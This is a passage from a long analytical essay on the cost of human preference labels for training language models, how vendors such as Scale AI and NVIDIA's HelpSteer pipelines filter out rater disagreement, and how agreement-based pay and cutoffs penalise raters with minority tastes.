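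The comparison is biased toward Zhu and Kang's conclusion. The numerator is too large because labeling companies also have customers that didn't train any of these models, and the denominator leaves out data centers, experiments and failed runs. The result supports the narrower claim that human data is expensive relative to the final training run. Zhu and Kang also estimate that the 140,000 training examples for the MiniMax-M1 model would cost $14 million, against $500,000 for computation, but this assumes a hypothetical price of $100 per example for human labeling, not what MiniMax paid.

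*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, a 2025 position paper, estimates the cost of paying people to produce the training datasets of 64 models from scratch. That total includes the vast amount of text that developers normally get without paying its writers, so it is a poor guide to the price of preference labels.

### Whether money is the limit

A leading laboratory could afford several raters per comparison. Anthropic's 2022 release has about 160,000 comparisons. If each judgment took 15 minutes and paid $16 an hour, ten judgments per comparison would cost about $9 million including the vendor's share, or less than 1 percent of a $1 billion budget. At the specialist rate, they would cost about $63 million, or 6 percent of that budget.

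However, the same $9 million could buy one judgment on each of 1.6 million comparisons. An ordinary reward model usually benefits more from new comparisons than from repeated judgments, so the real limit on adding raters at a company of this size is the value of the new comparisons it would give up.

Money is a tighter constraint for smaller developers. Lambert's example of a smaller data purchase is a contract of about $500,000. At the generalist rate, that would buy about 87,500 judgments, enough for ten on each of 8,750 comparisons. At the specialist rate, it would buy ten judgments on each of only about 1,260 comparisons.

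Even a developer with plenty of money may not find enough specialists. Foody told Fast Company that demand was three to four times what Mercor could supply. Vendors like to describe their product as scarce, but Lambert, who writes from the buyer's side, also reports that vendors are short of supply and that customers must book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. A developer that asks ten mathematicians to assess one proof therefore loses time they could have spent on nine others, even if it can pay them all.

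A second opinion is more attractive when the item was expensive to produce. The Chinese feature describes a retail expert who wrote requests that a model would fail, with a time limit that fell from eight hours per task to three and a half. If a second expert needed an hour to judge the result, that opinion would cost less than a third as much as another task.

### Costs outside the price per label

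Delay makes preference labels less useful, because they work best when the responses come from a recent version of the model in training. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the first weeks go to calibration and the developer hopes to see improvement by the fourth or fifth. A team that isn't ready may keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts.

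Waiting for several raters makes this schedule harder to keep. If each rater independently has a 90 percent chance of finishing within a week, a comparison that needs ten raters has only a 35 percent chance of being complete by then ($0.9^{10}$). The developer can avoid most of the delay by training on whatever labels have arrived, if its code accepts different numbers of labels per comparison. Slow delivery is probably a bigger problem with specialists, because generalists are often available. Two-thirds of the workers in the Communications Workers of America survey spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks.

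**Recruitment.** A developer that wants to measure disagreement needs more raters, not just more hours from its current ones, and finding and screening each new rater has a fixed cost. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor offers $250 for a successful referral. That bonus would add 25 cents to the cost of each judgment if the new rater made 1,000 of them, but $12.50 if the rater made only 20. The larger figure is more than three times the pay for 15 minutes at $16 an hour.

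Recruiting in several countries can lower wage costs, but the developer or its vendor must translate instructions, find reviewers who know each language and check that raters understood the task the same way. Otherwise, a mistranslated instruction could look like a cultural difference.

Demographic data would help a developer check whether its raters resemble its users, but holding it creates duties under privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. A vendor that replaces names with codes still has these duties if it can link the codes to people.

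Keeping workers' data can expose a company to lawsuits. *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reports at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor in the weeks after a data breach. The suits contain allegations, not findings, and they don't show how much collecting demographics costs. A developer can avoid part of this risk by keeping each rater's judgments under a pseudonymous identifier without asking about religion or politics.

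**Engineering.** Lambert advises teams to have their training infrastructure, evaluations and plans ready before data deliveries begin, because data that doesn't fit the existing pipeline often goes out of date. Collecting several labels per comparison requires changes throughout the pipeline. For example, a team would have to split its data by comparison, because splitting at random by row would put some labels for a comparison in the training set and others in the test set, which would inflate the test results. Most of this work is done only once, so it matters less to a company that buys data every month than to a team running its first project.

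### Cheaper labels from models

Since 2022, developers have been able to ask a language model which response is better and train on its answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person, excluding the cost of training raters and setting up the model. In *HRLAIF* (2024), having three people label one pair of responses cost ¥6.3, while having a model label a prompt with nine responses cost ¥0.32. Lambert now estimates that a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. At that price, the $40 that ten generalists earn for one comparison would buy at least 4,000 model labels.

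Labels from a model are cheap but can be wrong. In *HRLAIF*, basic labeling by a model was only 56 percent accurate on mathematics prompts. A multi-stage method raised this to 80 percent and increased the average cost per prompt by only ¥0.03. Preference labels are harder to check because there is no answer key. If the labeling model favors long responses, the model trained on its labels will too.

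Asking the same model ten times does not replace ten raters, because its answers may vary but come from one set of learned tendencies. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model-generated preferences have low noise and high bias. If "noise" includes real disagreement, as it does in ordinary reward-model training, then model labels are convenient partly because they leave out the differences a perspectivist developer wants to keep. Panels of simulated raters are meant to restore some of those differences.

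The statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that combine many biased model labels with a small amount of good human data. Suppose a model prefers the longer response in 80 percent of cases, but people do so in only 65 percent of a representative sample that both have judged. The developer can then correct for the model's 15-point overstatement of this preference. Having ten generalists judge each of 1,000 such comparisons would cost about $57,000, including the vendor's share.

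Labeling by a model makes extra raters more affordable on a small set but much less attractive on the main training set. A manager who once had to choose between a second rater's label and one new human comparison can now spend the same money on hundreds of new comparisons labeled by a model.

### Written criteria

Developers also increasingly pay specialists to write rubrics, which list what a good response should contain. A language model can then use a rubric to grade many responses to a prompt without asking a person each time. The Chinese feature attributes the shift to the limits of chatbots trained on ratings, which sounded clever but remained unreliable. Programming was an exception because a computer could check whether code worked, and laboratories began paying professionals to create comparable tests for other kinds of work.

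Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, and people are unlikely to object to it. They could easily disagree about others, which ask for "a sense of intrigue and mystery" and for responses without unnecessary details. The two MultiPref raters disagreed over whether a list of blue cocktails should begin with friendly remarks. A criterion against unnecessary details might have settled that question in favor of the direct response before anyone gave a rating, and the data would then show no disagreement.

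A single standard is reasonable for many specialist tasks. A contract summary with the wrong termination date is bad whatever the reader's tastes. A single standard becomes a problem when the same method covers tone, caution or political balance, where the writer of the criterion chooses between defensible preferences. A rubric could leave such choices open or include alternatives, but only if someone knew that people disagree.

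Commissioning several independent rubrics is expensive. If a specialist paid $111 an hour needs three hours to write a prompt, an ideal answer and its criteria, one set costs $333 in pay and ten independent sets cost $3,330. Developers can avoid this cost by having models write the criteria, but they would lose the specialist's judgment.

### How much generalist rating remains

The evidence points to a large shift in spending toward expert work, but not to the disappearance of human preference rating. Perrigo reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were mainly seeking data from experts, after new reasoning models increased the demand for worked solutions to hard problems. According to the newsletter Breaking Even This Week, Scale AI closed its Dallas team of generalist contractors that October to focus on expert work. The closure is weak evidence about the industry, since the work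 could have moved to competitors.

Ordinary rating work continues. The Meta project that Mercor replaced in late 2025 employed about 5,000 data labelers at its peak, although Futurism doesn't say how many of them compared responses. The Chinese feature from October 2026 describes a worker who judged a chatbot's conversations with users for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Project Lily is another recent example.

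Lambert wrote in September 2026 that models have largely replaced people in producing example answers for training. For preference data, he reports that academic experiments find model-generated preferences perform about as well as human ones, but that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. He recommends that new teams start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback later.

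No laboratory has published what share of its preference labels comes from generalists. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. But Prolific also recruits people for academic surveys, so many participants may never compare two chatbot responses.

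## How vendor pipelines remove disagreement before delivery

A developer that pays several people to judge each response may still end up with data that shows no disagreement. Vendors and developers both remove disagreement at several points in a labeling project, usually for understandable reasons.

In a typical project, the developer hires a vendor and writes guidelines for the raters. The vendor recruits and tests the raters, then calibrates them by correcting their early work until they apply the guidelines in the same way. Raters then produce the labels, reviewers check them, and the developer decides what to accept. Few companies publish the details, but OpenAI did in its 2022 account of InstructGPT, and NVIDIA did in its accounts of the HelpSteer datasets, most of which it built with raters from Scale AI.

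### The client's guidelines

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reproduces the guidelines NVIDIA gave to raters who compared pairs of responses. The guidelines put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and raters had to favor the higher priority when two of these conflicted. A rater who preferred a clear answer with a small error to a correct but muddled one therefore had to vote against that preference.

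The guidelines also settled matters on which careful people differ. If two responses were otherwise tied, raters had to pick the shorter one. If a question had no definitive answer, they had to prefer the response that expressed uncertainty. In the MultiPref example about whether a language model would need a body to be sentient, this rule favors the response that left the question open over the one that simply said no. Raters could still disagree about whether the question has a definitive answer, but they couldn't choose the simple no just because they like direct answers.

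During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater could pick opposite responses to the same prompt under the two sets of instructions without changing their mind about either response.

NVIDIA had a language model sort raters' written justifications by topic. About 90 percent discussed qualities close to the guidelines, such as relevance, truthfulness or concision, and only 6 percent discussed style, such as friendliness or humor. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guidance worked. It may have, but a rater who expects a reviewer to read the justification has good reason to cite an approved criterion, even if something else decided the choice.

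The client benefits most from detailed guidelines, because the labels then describe the product it wants to build. Raters benefit too, since they don't have to guess what the client means by a good response.

### Recruitment and the qualification test

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with about 1,000 raters, all based in the United States and fluent in English. NVIDIA removed prompts that were in other languages or contained code because it didn't expect these raters to be able to judge them. Removing the prompts was sensible, but with only US-based raters, the dataset contained no opinions from people living anywhere else.

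Applicants then have to qualify. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that applicants for the original HelpSteer dataset took a training course and completed preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join. HelpSteer2 largely reused that screening process.

OpenAI published its criteria for InstructGPT in more detail. It used four:

- how often a candidate agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political
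- how often the candidate's rankings of responses agreed with the researchers' rankings
- how well the candidate wrote answers to sensitive prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to identify sensitive speech for

OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on sensitivity labels and comparisons, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. It also wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive speech about many groups. It could not legally hire people by demographic category, so the last criterion was candidates' assessment of their own ability to recognise such speech.

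An agreement cutoff can reject a careful person with unusual tastes. Suppose a fifth of the test comparisons are matters of taste, and a careful candidate agrees with the researchers on 90 percent of the others. She scores 92 percent if she shares their tastes, but only 72 percent if she has the opposite tastes. A careless candidate who shares the researchers' tastes but makes a mistake on every fifth comparison scores 80 percent, so a cutoff between 72 and 80 percent would pass the careless candidate and reject the careful one with opposite tastes.

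The cutoffs were soft and OpenAI used its judgment to make the final choice, so the careful candidate might still have got the job. The raters OpenAI hired agreed only about 73 percent of the time, so the screening did not produce a uniform team, but it did give the researchers people whose judgments they could trust without checking every label. OpenAI also kept the team to about 40 people so that its researchers could communicate closely with them.

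### Calibration

Some early disagreement comes from gaps in the instructions. During HelpSteer2, NVIDIA and Scale AI had to clarify whether a response's coherence depended on earlier turns in the conversation, and how to score helpfulness when the user's request was unclear. A fixed rule about coherence loses little useful information, but one about unclear requests may hide a real difference between users, because some want the model to guess what they meant and others want it to ask.

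Calibration may also change how strongly raters express their preferences. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied raters for general, science and code prompts, while a second vendor, Translated, supplied them for prompts in 13 languages other than English. The combined judgments of Scale AI's raters mostly favored one response clearly, but those of Translated's raters clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

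Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, and their judgments clustered around a tie. The code prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones, yet produced strong preferences.

These differences matter because NVIDIA's preferred training formula uses the strength of each judgment. If $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the training loss for a comparison is

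$$L = -m \ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

One "much better" judgment counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. If a vendor teaches its raters to give bold ratings, their comparisons will outweigh those of a vendor whose raters hedge, even if both groups have equally strong opinions.

### Production and review in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness. Three raters scored each response at first. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, the vendor added two more. The average was 3.41 raters per response, which implies that about a fifth of responses needed the extra pair ($3 + 2 \times 0.205 = 3.41$).

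NVIDIA paid for additional ratings to resolve disagreement, then kept only the three that were closest together. If the first three raters gave a response 4, 4 and 1, and two more gave it 4 and 1, the dataset would keep the three 4s and drop both 1s, even though two of the five raters found the response poor.

Scale AI put every judgment through automated checks and at least two human reviews. It removed the work of raters it considered "untrusted" or whose agreement with others was consistently low. NVIDIA then dropped about 10 percent of the samples because their remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" as well as misunderstandings, and describe the threshold as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

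Together, the vendor and the research team excluded about half of all judgments. If the average of 3.41 raters per response covers every judgment, keeping three per response and dropping a tenth of the samples would remove only about 21 percent of the judgments. Most of the exclusions would then have come from earlier steps, such as reviews and the removal of raters.

NVIDIA measured inter-rater agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the differences between raters' scores with those expected by chance:

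$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same response, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared difference expected from pairing their scores at random. Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Attribute | Kappa at first | Rise during the project | Rise from the final filter | Final kappa |
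|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

The first rise, from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness, is hard to interpret because several changes contributed to it. Clearer guidelines and better checking can make people more accurate, but keeping only the three closest judgments raises agreement whether or not anyone has improved. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three must make the same choice, so a client that kept only the three most similar choices would always see perfect agreement.

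The last filter is easier to assess because NVIDIA applied it to helpfulness alone. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which raters scored very similarly to helpfulness, but by only 0.012 for verbosity and 0.011 for complexity. If the filter had mainly removed careless work, agreement on verbosity and complexity should have risen more. This suggests that raters disagreed specifically about whether the removed responses were helpful, either because some raters missed a factual error or because they wanted different things.

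These steps let Scale AI cite a high agreement score as evidence of quality, and they gave NVIDIA labels that it expected to be easier for a reward model to learn.

### Whether the filtering improved the reward model

Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 scored well on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a good response and a worse one. A model gets a task right if it scores the good response higher. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 percent after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 79.1 percent on Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset, 73.9 percent on Anthropic's 2022 data and 66.1 percent on the original HelpSteer. A larger NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0 percent, the highest result on the main leaderboard in June 2024.

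None of these comparisons isolates the effect of filtering. The original HelpSteer had only one rater per response. When NVIDIA added raters for its successor, it also changed the prompts, clarified the guidelines, and used stronger models, whose responses were three times as long on average. The ablation in the main results, an experiment that changes one part of the method at a time, varies the example answers used to train the language model, not the filter on raters' judgments.

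Wang and colleagues report that they found rater agreement to be crucial for training in their initial explorations, which explains why NVIDIA paid for so much checking. The published scores show only that a heavily filtered dataset of about 10,000 response pairs can train a strong reward model. To test the effect of the filter, NVIDIA would have to train the same reward model on the same prompts with and without the excluded judgments.

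### How a split vote becomes unanimous

NVIDIA used a similar filter for HelpSteer2-Preference. Three to five raters compared the two responses to each prompt on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). They could not choose 0, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

NVIDIA again kept the three most similar judgments for each comparison and dropped the comparison if those three spanned more than two points. For each remaining comparison, it averaged the three judgments and rounded to the nearest whole number. It did not train on comparisons with an average of 0.

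| Raters' judgments | Three kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | Used in training, with Response 2 as the winner |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Dropped, because the judgments span four points |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Left out of training, because the average rounds to 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Used in training, with Response 2 as the winner |

Together, these rules leave only comparisons in which the three raters whose judgments NVIDIA kept all preferred the same response. Raters can't choose 0, so two judgments on opposite sides can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Any mix of three such judgments averages a third of a point in one direction, which rounds to 0, so the comparison is excluded.

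The first filter removed 10 percent of comparisons, and 22 percent of the rest averaged 0. Raters made no new judgments, but kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 and then to 0.878.

Disagreements over taste are especially likely to be removed. NVIDIA told raters to choose "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of personal preference. That choice is scored −1 or 1, depending on which response the rater prefers. If the three ratings NVIDIA keeps include both scores, the comparison is not used for training.

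Suppose a comparison enters training, labeled unanimous, whenever at least three raters agree. If 70 percent of people slightly prefer one response and 30 percent slightly prefer the other, three raters have a 37 percent chance of all agreeing. With five raters, at least three will always agree, so the comparison always enters training as unanimous. The majority's choice wins 84 percent of the time and the minority's 16 percent. Under this rule, paying for more raters makes a contested comparison more likely to look settled.

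### What changed in HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3-Preference contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA required relevant degrees for science prompts, software engineering experience for code and fluency for other languages. The raters included people whom HelpSteer2 had excluded, but NVIDIA still averaged the three most similar judgments. Wang and colleagues explain that large remaining differences suggest a task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, reached 0.890, which they attribute to stricter recruitment, quality control and the filtering.

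The filter became stricter in one respect. For HelpSteer2-Preference, when a rater judged that neither response was valid, NVIDIA ignored that judgment but could still use the other raters' choices. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA removed the whole comparison if even one rater made that judgment. However, it included comparisons with an average of 0 in the public release, though it still didn't use them to train its reward models.

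Researchers can recover some of the lost disagreement because individual judgments are now available for both datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used HelpSteer2's individual scores to find pairs where raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These made up 24 percent of roughly 12,000 pairs. The final HelpSteer2 dataset has 10,681 pairs, so the larger set probably includes many of those that NVIDIA's last filter removed.

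*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test that withheld one rater's choice from HelpSteer3's individual judgments and checked whether the other raters' choices predicted it. When the others all favored the same response, the withheld choice matched theirs 3.65 percentage points more often if their preferences were strong than if they were weak. A second check compared the final labels with the judgments that had produced them and found 100 percent agreement wherever the label was not a tie. The filter guarantees this agreement, so the second check does not measure how often a new rater would agree.

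### Agreement by discussion

A vendor can ask raters to discuss their differences and submit one answer, instead of filtering out the minority's judgment. Discussion can fix errors that filtering would hide. If one rater notices a false claim and two miss it, the majority's label is wrong, but all three may choose correctly after talking.

Raters who disagree about taste still have to settle on one answer during the discussion. One rater may be persuaded, defer to a more confident colleague or give in to finish the task, and the final label is the same in all three cases. A client can reverse a filter if it has kept the original judgments, but if the vendor records only the answer after the discussion, nobody can recover the raters' initial judgments.

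The vendor benefits from a consistent batch and fewer disputes with the client. To preserve the disagreement, it would have to save each rater's first answer before the conversation begins.

### How labels become separated from raters

Even when a dataset keeps every judgment, a developer may not be able to tell which ones came from the same person. Large companies often divide rating work among several vendors. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes thousands of outsourced workers who reviewed answers from Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. The article relays reporting by Bloomberg, which interviewed workers at two of Google's contractors, Appen and Accenture. The Communications Workers of America quotes a rater who works on Google products through a third, Telus.

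A fourth company, GlobalLogic, contracted thousands of American raters for Google's AI, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which cites a September 2025 Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal. One rater described pressure to work faster while handling sensitive medical topics, including chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Some disagreement under such pressure will come from haste, so a vendor has a legitimate reason to check outlying judgments.

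Each vendor probably uses its own rater identifiers, so a rater who moves from one vendor to another could appear to the client as two different people, each with a short history. To link the two records, the client would need the vendors to share identifying information, which creates the privacy duties that pseudonyms are meant to reduce.

It can also be unclear what the ratings are for. Google told the Guardian that its raters' feedback helps measure how well its systems work but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models", but Futurism describes the raters as training Google's AI. If Google is right, removing disagreement from these ratings would mainly affect its tests, where several opinions per item are often more valuable than in training. Google denied only a direct impact, so test results may still influence which model it releases.

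Confidentiality limits what raters and developers can learn from each other. Some raters never find out which company's model they are judging, so they can't know who its intended users are. A developer that receives only pseudonymous labels can't ask a dissenting rater for an explanation unless the vendor passes on the question. Written justifications help, but only if the vendor keeps them through review and delivers them to the developer.

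Short projects leave little information about each rater. HelpSteer3-Preference kept three judgments for each of 40,476 comparisons, an average of about 19 judgments per rater, though the split is probably uneven. Nineteen judgments are too few to tell whether someone consistently prefers, say, cautious answers. InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters ranked responses to about 51,000 prompts for the reward model, an average of nearly 1,300 prompts each. OpenAI therefore had far more information about each rater's preferences, but it usually had only one rater per prompt, so it could seldom compare two raters' rankings of the same responses.

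Once a project ends, it is also harder to ask the same raters twice, which is one way to tell whether they disagree with each other or are individually unsure. If the vendor has moved them to other work, the developer would have to find them again, possibly through a different company and under new identifiers.

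## Agreement as the test for paying and keeping raters

A company that buys preference labels sees which response a rater chose, but not how carefully the rater read either one. Someone who compares two responses for 15 minutes can submit the same label as someone who clicks after 15 seconds. Most comparisons have no answer key, so the company can't grade the work directly, but it can check whether a rater's choices match other people's. This catches a lot of bad work, but if the result decides who gets paid or kept, it also gives raters a reason to hide real disagreement.

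### Why buyers check for agreement

Buyers have good reason to worry about bad work. Besides the rater who admitted to choosing at random, the International Business Times Australia article describes contractors on OpenAI projects who lost their jobs for having AI do their work. A rater who submits a chatbot's choice between two responses earns a human wage for a label the buyer could have gotten from a model for less than a cent.

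For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who post data tasks on crowdwork platforms, mostly Amazon Mechanical Turk. One requester wrote a tool to detect pasted text, another logged keystrokes, and a third rejected work completed much faster than the team's own trials. Such checks miss a rater who waits before clicking at random, and they can penalise an experienced rater who works fast.

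Other requesters compared workers' answers with one another. Some took the most common label as correct and rejected submissions that differed from it. Only 14 of the 52 interviewees worked on commercial products, and the interviews ended in January 2023, so the interviews are better evidence of how buyers of crowdwork think than of how RLHF vendors operate now.

The main alternative to testing raters by agreement is the gold question, a test item with an answer fixed in advance. Gold questions cost money because the buyer pays for answers it already has. Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, therefore suggests combining them with agreement to find fraudulent workers on a limited budget. A buyer that already has several raters per item can calculate agreement without paying for more labels.

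Disagreement can also increase what a buyer pays for labels. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Full Characterization of Adaptively Strong Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing*, analyze a widely used procedure in which a buyer keeps collecting votes until one answer leads by a fixed margin. With a margin of three votes, a comparison takes about 3.2 votes on average if 97 percent of raters favor the same response, and about 6.4 if raters split 70 to 30.

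### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons. Both choose the longer response on 70, both choose the shorter on 10, and they disagree on the remaining 20, so their raw agreement is 80 percent.

Some of those matches would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which NVIDIA used in a weighted form for HelpSteer2, corrects for this. Its basic formula is

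$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall habits but chose independently of the other. Each rater chose the longer response 80 times out of 100, so $p_e = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ and kappa is $0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38.

Most projects, though, show the two responses in random order and record whether the rater picked the first or the second, rather than the longer or the shorter. Each of these raters would then pick the first about half the time, which makes $p_e = 0.5$ and kappa 0.6. Kappa is much higher for the same choices because it corrects only for habits that are visible in the labels, and these labels don't show that both raters usually favor length.

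Neither measure shows why raters disagree. On a comparison that splits 70 to 30, two randomly chosen raters agree 58 percent of the time, whether the crowd is divided or unsure. A distracted crowd produces the same split if everyone who reads the responses prefers the same one but 60 percent of the answers are random clicks, because the preferred response then gets 70 percent of the answers ($0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$). With responses in random order, kappa is 0.16 in all three cases. A vendor should replace the distracted raters, but the raters in the other two crowds are not at fault.

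High agreement is ambiguous too, since raters may match because they read carefully or because they use the same shortcut.

### What low agreement did to an early OpenAI project

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one of OpenAI's first attempts to train a language model on human preferences. Scale AI supplied the raters, who chose among four texts. In one task they picked the happiest continuation of a story, and in another the best summary of a Reddit post. The table shows how often two people picked the same text.

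| Pair | Happiest continuation | Best summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 25% | 25% |
| Two Scale AI raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The researchers who designed the tasks and wrote the instructions disagreed with each other almost four times in ten, even though they were trying to be consistent. Their agreement was just under 0.5 after correcting for the one-in-four chance of a random match. A vendor that expected much more agreement from its freelancers would have been holding them to a higher standard than the researchers met.

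On summaries, the raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, possibly because they shared a shortcut. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the original post, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters simply checked for copying, which is quick and usually rules out false statements. Raters who all did this would agree with one another without judging the summaries as the researchers wanted. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the researchers labeled only 100 items per task, and the paper's main text reports 38 and 46 percent agreement between researchers and raters, contradicting the more detailed table in its appendix.

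Scale AI checked its freelancers with gold questions. To make these, a few trusted raters judged a large number of items, and the company kept those on which several agreed. It then mixed these items into the freelancers' work and removed people who did badly on them.

Using only test items on which trusted raters agree should protect freelancers with minority tastes, because trusted raters will often disagree on contested items. But some contested items will still pass. When three trusted raters all agree on a two-way comparison that splits raters 70 to 30, the "correct" answer will be the majority's 93 percent of the time.

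Ziegler and colleagues write that the low agreement complicated quality control. An honest rater could easily fail to give the expected answer, so bad raters were hard to spot quickly. They trained the model while labels were still arriving, and by the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

An earlier version of the task asked for scores from 1 to 10, which caused a different problem. Good raters often used the scale differently, but when most scores clustered around 7 and 8, someone who always answered 7 would have looked fairly reliable and could have passed the filter.

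Checking was also expensive because Scale AI had to pay for answers to gold questions and throw away work from people it removed. In a short project, these costs could easily exceed the cost of the labels that OpenAI used.

Ziegler and colleagues doubted that buying more labels and averaging them would solve all this. They suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary instead of choosing the best one. Two people who disagree about the worst flaw may still accept that both flaws are real, and they wrote that "more agreement eases data quality control and the overall experimental process". This is a good way to find factual errors, but preference labels are also meant to show which flaws people mind more. If one summary is dull and the other leaves out a detail, the developer can't learn that from a list of flaws.

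### Paying raters to match

Suppose a vendor pays a rater a 50-cent bonus whenever her choice matches that of another rater picked at random. If 30 percent of her peers share her view, she will win the bonus 30 percent of the time by answering honestly and 70 percent of the time by guessing what the majority will choose. Over 100 such comparisons, she would earn $15 by answering honestly and $35 by guessing.

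The incentive to guess the majority's answer gets stronger as more raters do it. If half of the minority started guessing, 85 percent of all answers would favor the majority's response, and an honest dissenter would earn the bonus only 15 percent of the time. If the whole minority guessed, the data would show perfect agreement, and anyone who dissented would earn no bonus.

If raters all chose the longer response, they would all earn the full bonus without having to read either one. Toloka's *Majority vote*, a guide to one of the platform's quality rules, describes a similar risk in a task where workers sort images into many categories. Their answers rarely match exactly, except when everyone reports that the image didn't load, and some of those reports may come from people clicking through in a hurry.

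Detailed guidelines and corrections during calibration are mainly meant to clarify the task, but they also help raters guess what others will choose. Payment rules that account for how common each answer is can weaken the incentive to guess, though they are harder to explain than a bonus for matching other raters.

It is unclear how often RLHF raters guess the majority's answer. Rothschild and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Kapania, Taylor and Wang, warn that requesters who look for consensus can silence or penalise workers with minority opinions. This is evidence that raters face pressure to agree, but it doesn't show how they respond. Buyers can't count the guesses from the labels either, because a guess at the majority's answer looks the same as an honest vote for it.

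### Who falls below a cutoff

A vendor can also use agreement without paying for individual matches, by removing raters whose overall score is too low. Suppose that 60 percent of comparisons are easy and raters match each other on them 95 percent of the time, while the other 40 percent split 70 to 30. A careful rater who always takes the majority's side on the contested comparisons will match a random peer

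$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.85$$

or 85 percent of the time. An equally careful rater who always takes the minority's side will match

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.69$$

or 69 percent of the time. If the cutoff is 75 percent, the vendor removes only the second rater. The table adds three other raters.

| Rater | Agreement with a random peer | Result at a 75 percent cutoff |
|---|---|---|
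| Careful, always sides with the majority | 85% | Stays |
| Careful, sides with the minority on half of contested comparisons | 77% | Stays |
| Sides with the majority, but clicks at random on a quarter of all comparisons | 76% | Stays |
| Careful, always sides with the minority | 69% | Removed |
| Clicks at random on everything | 50% | Removed |

The cutoff removes the worst rater, but it also removes a careful dissenter and keeps someone who ignores a quarter of the work. An agreement cutoff in a qualification test does the same.

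Raters with mixed tastes are unlikely to be removed, because a careful rater would have to side with the minority on more than five-eighths of the contested comparisons to fall below 75 percent agreement. The rule therefore mainly removes people who dissent consistently, and a developer needs those people to recognise when raters are divided and not just unsure.

Removing raters who often disagree with the majority makes the project look better. Suppose 70 of a vendor's 100 raters always side with the majority on contested comparisons and 30 never do. Removing the 30 raises average agreement from 80 percent to 97 percent, although none of the remaining raters has become more careful. If the vendor collects votes until one response leads by three, the average comparison also needs fewer votes, about 3.1 instead of 4.5, and so costs less.

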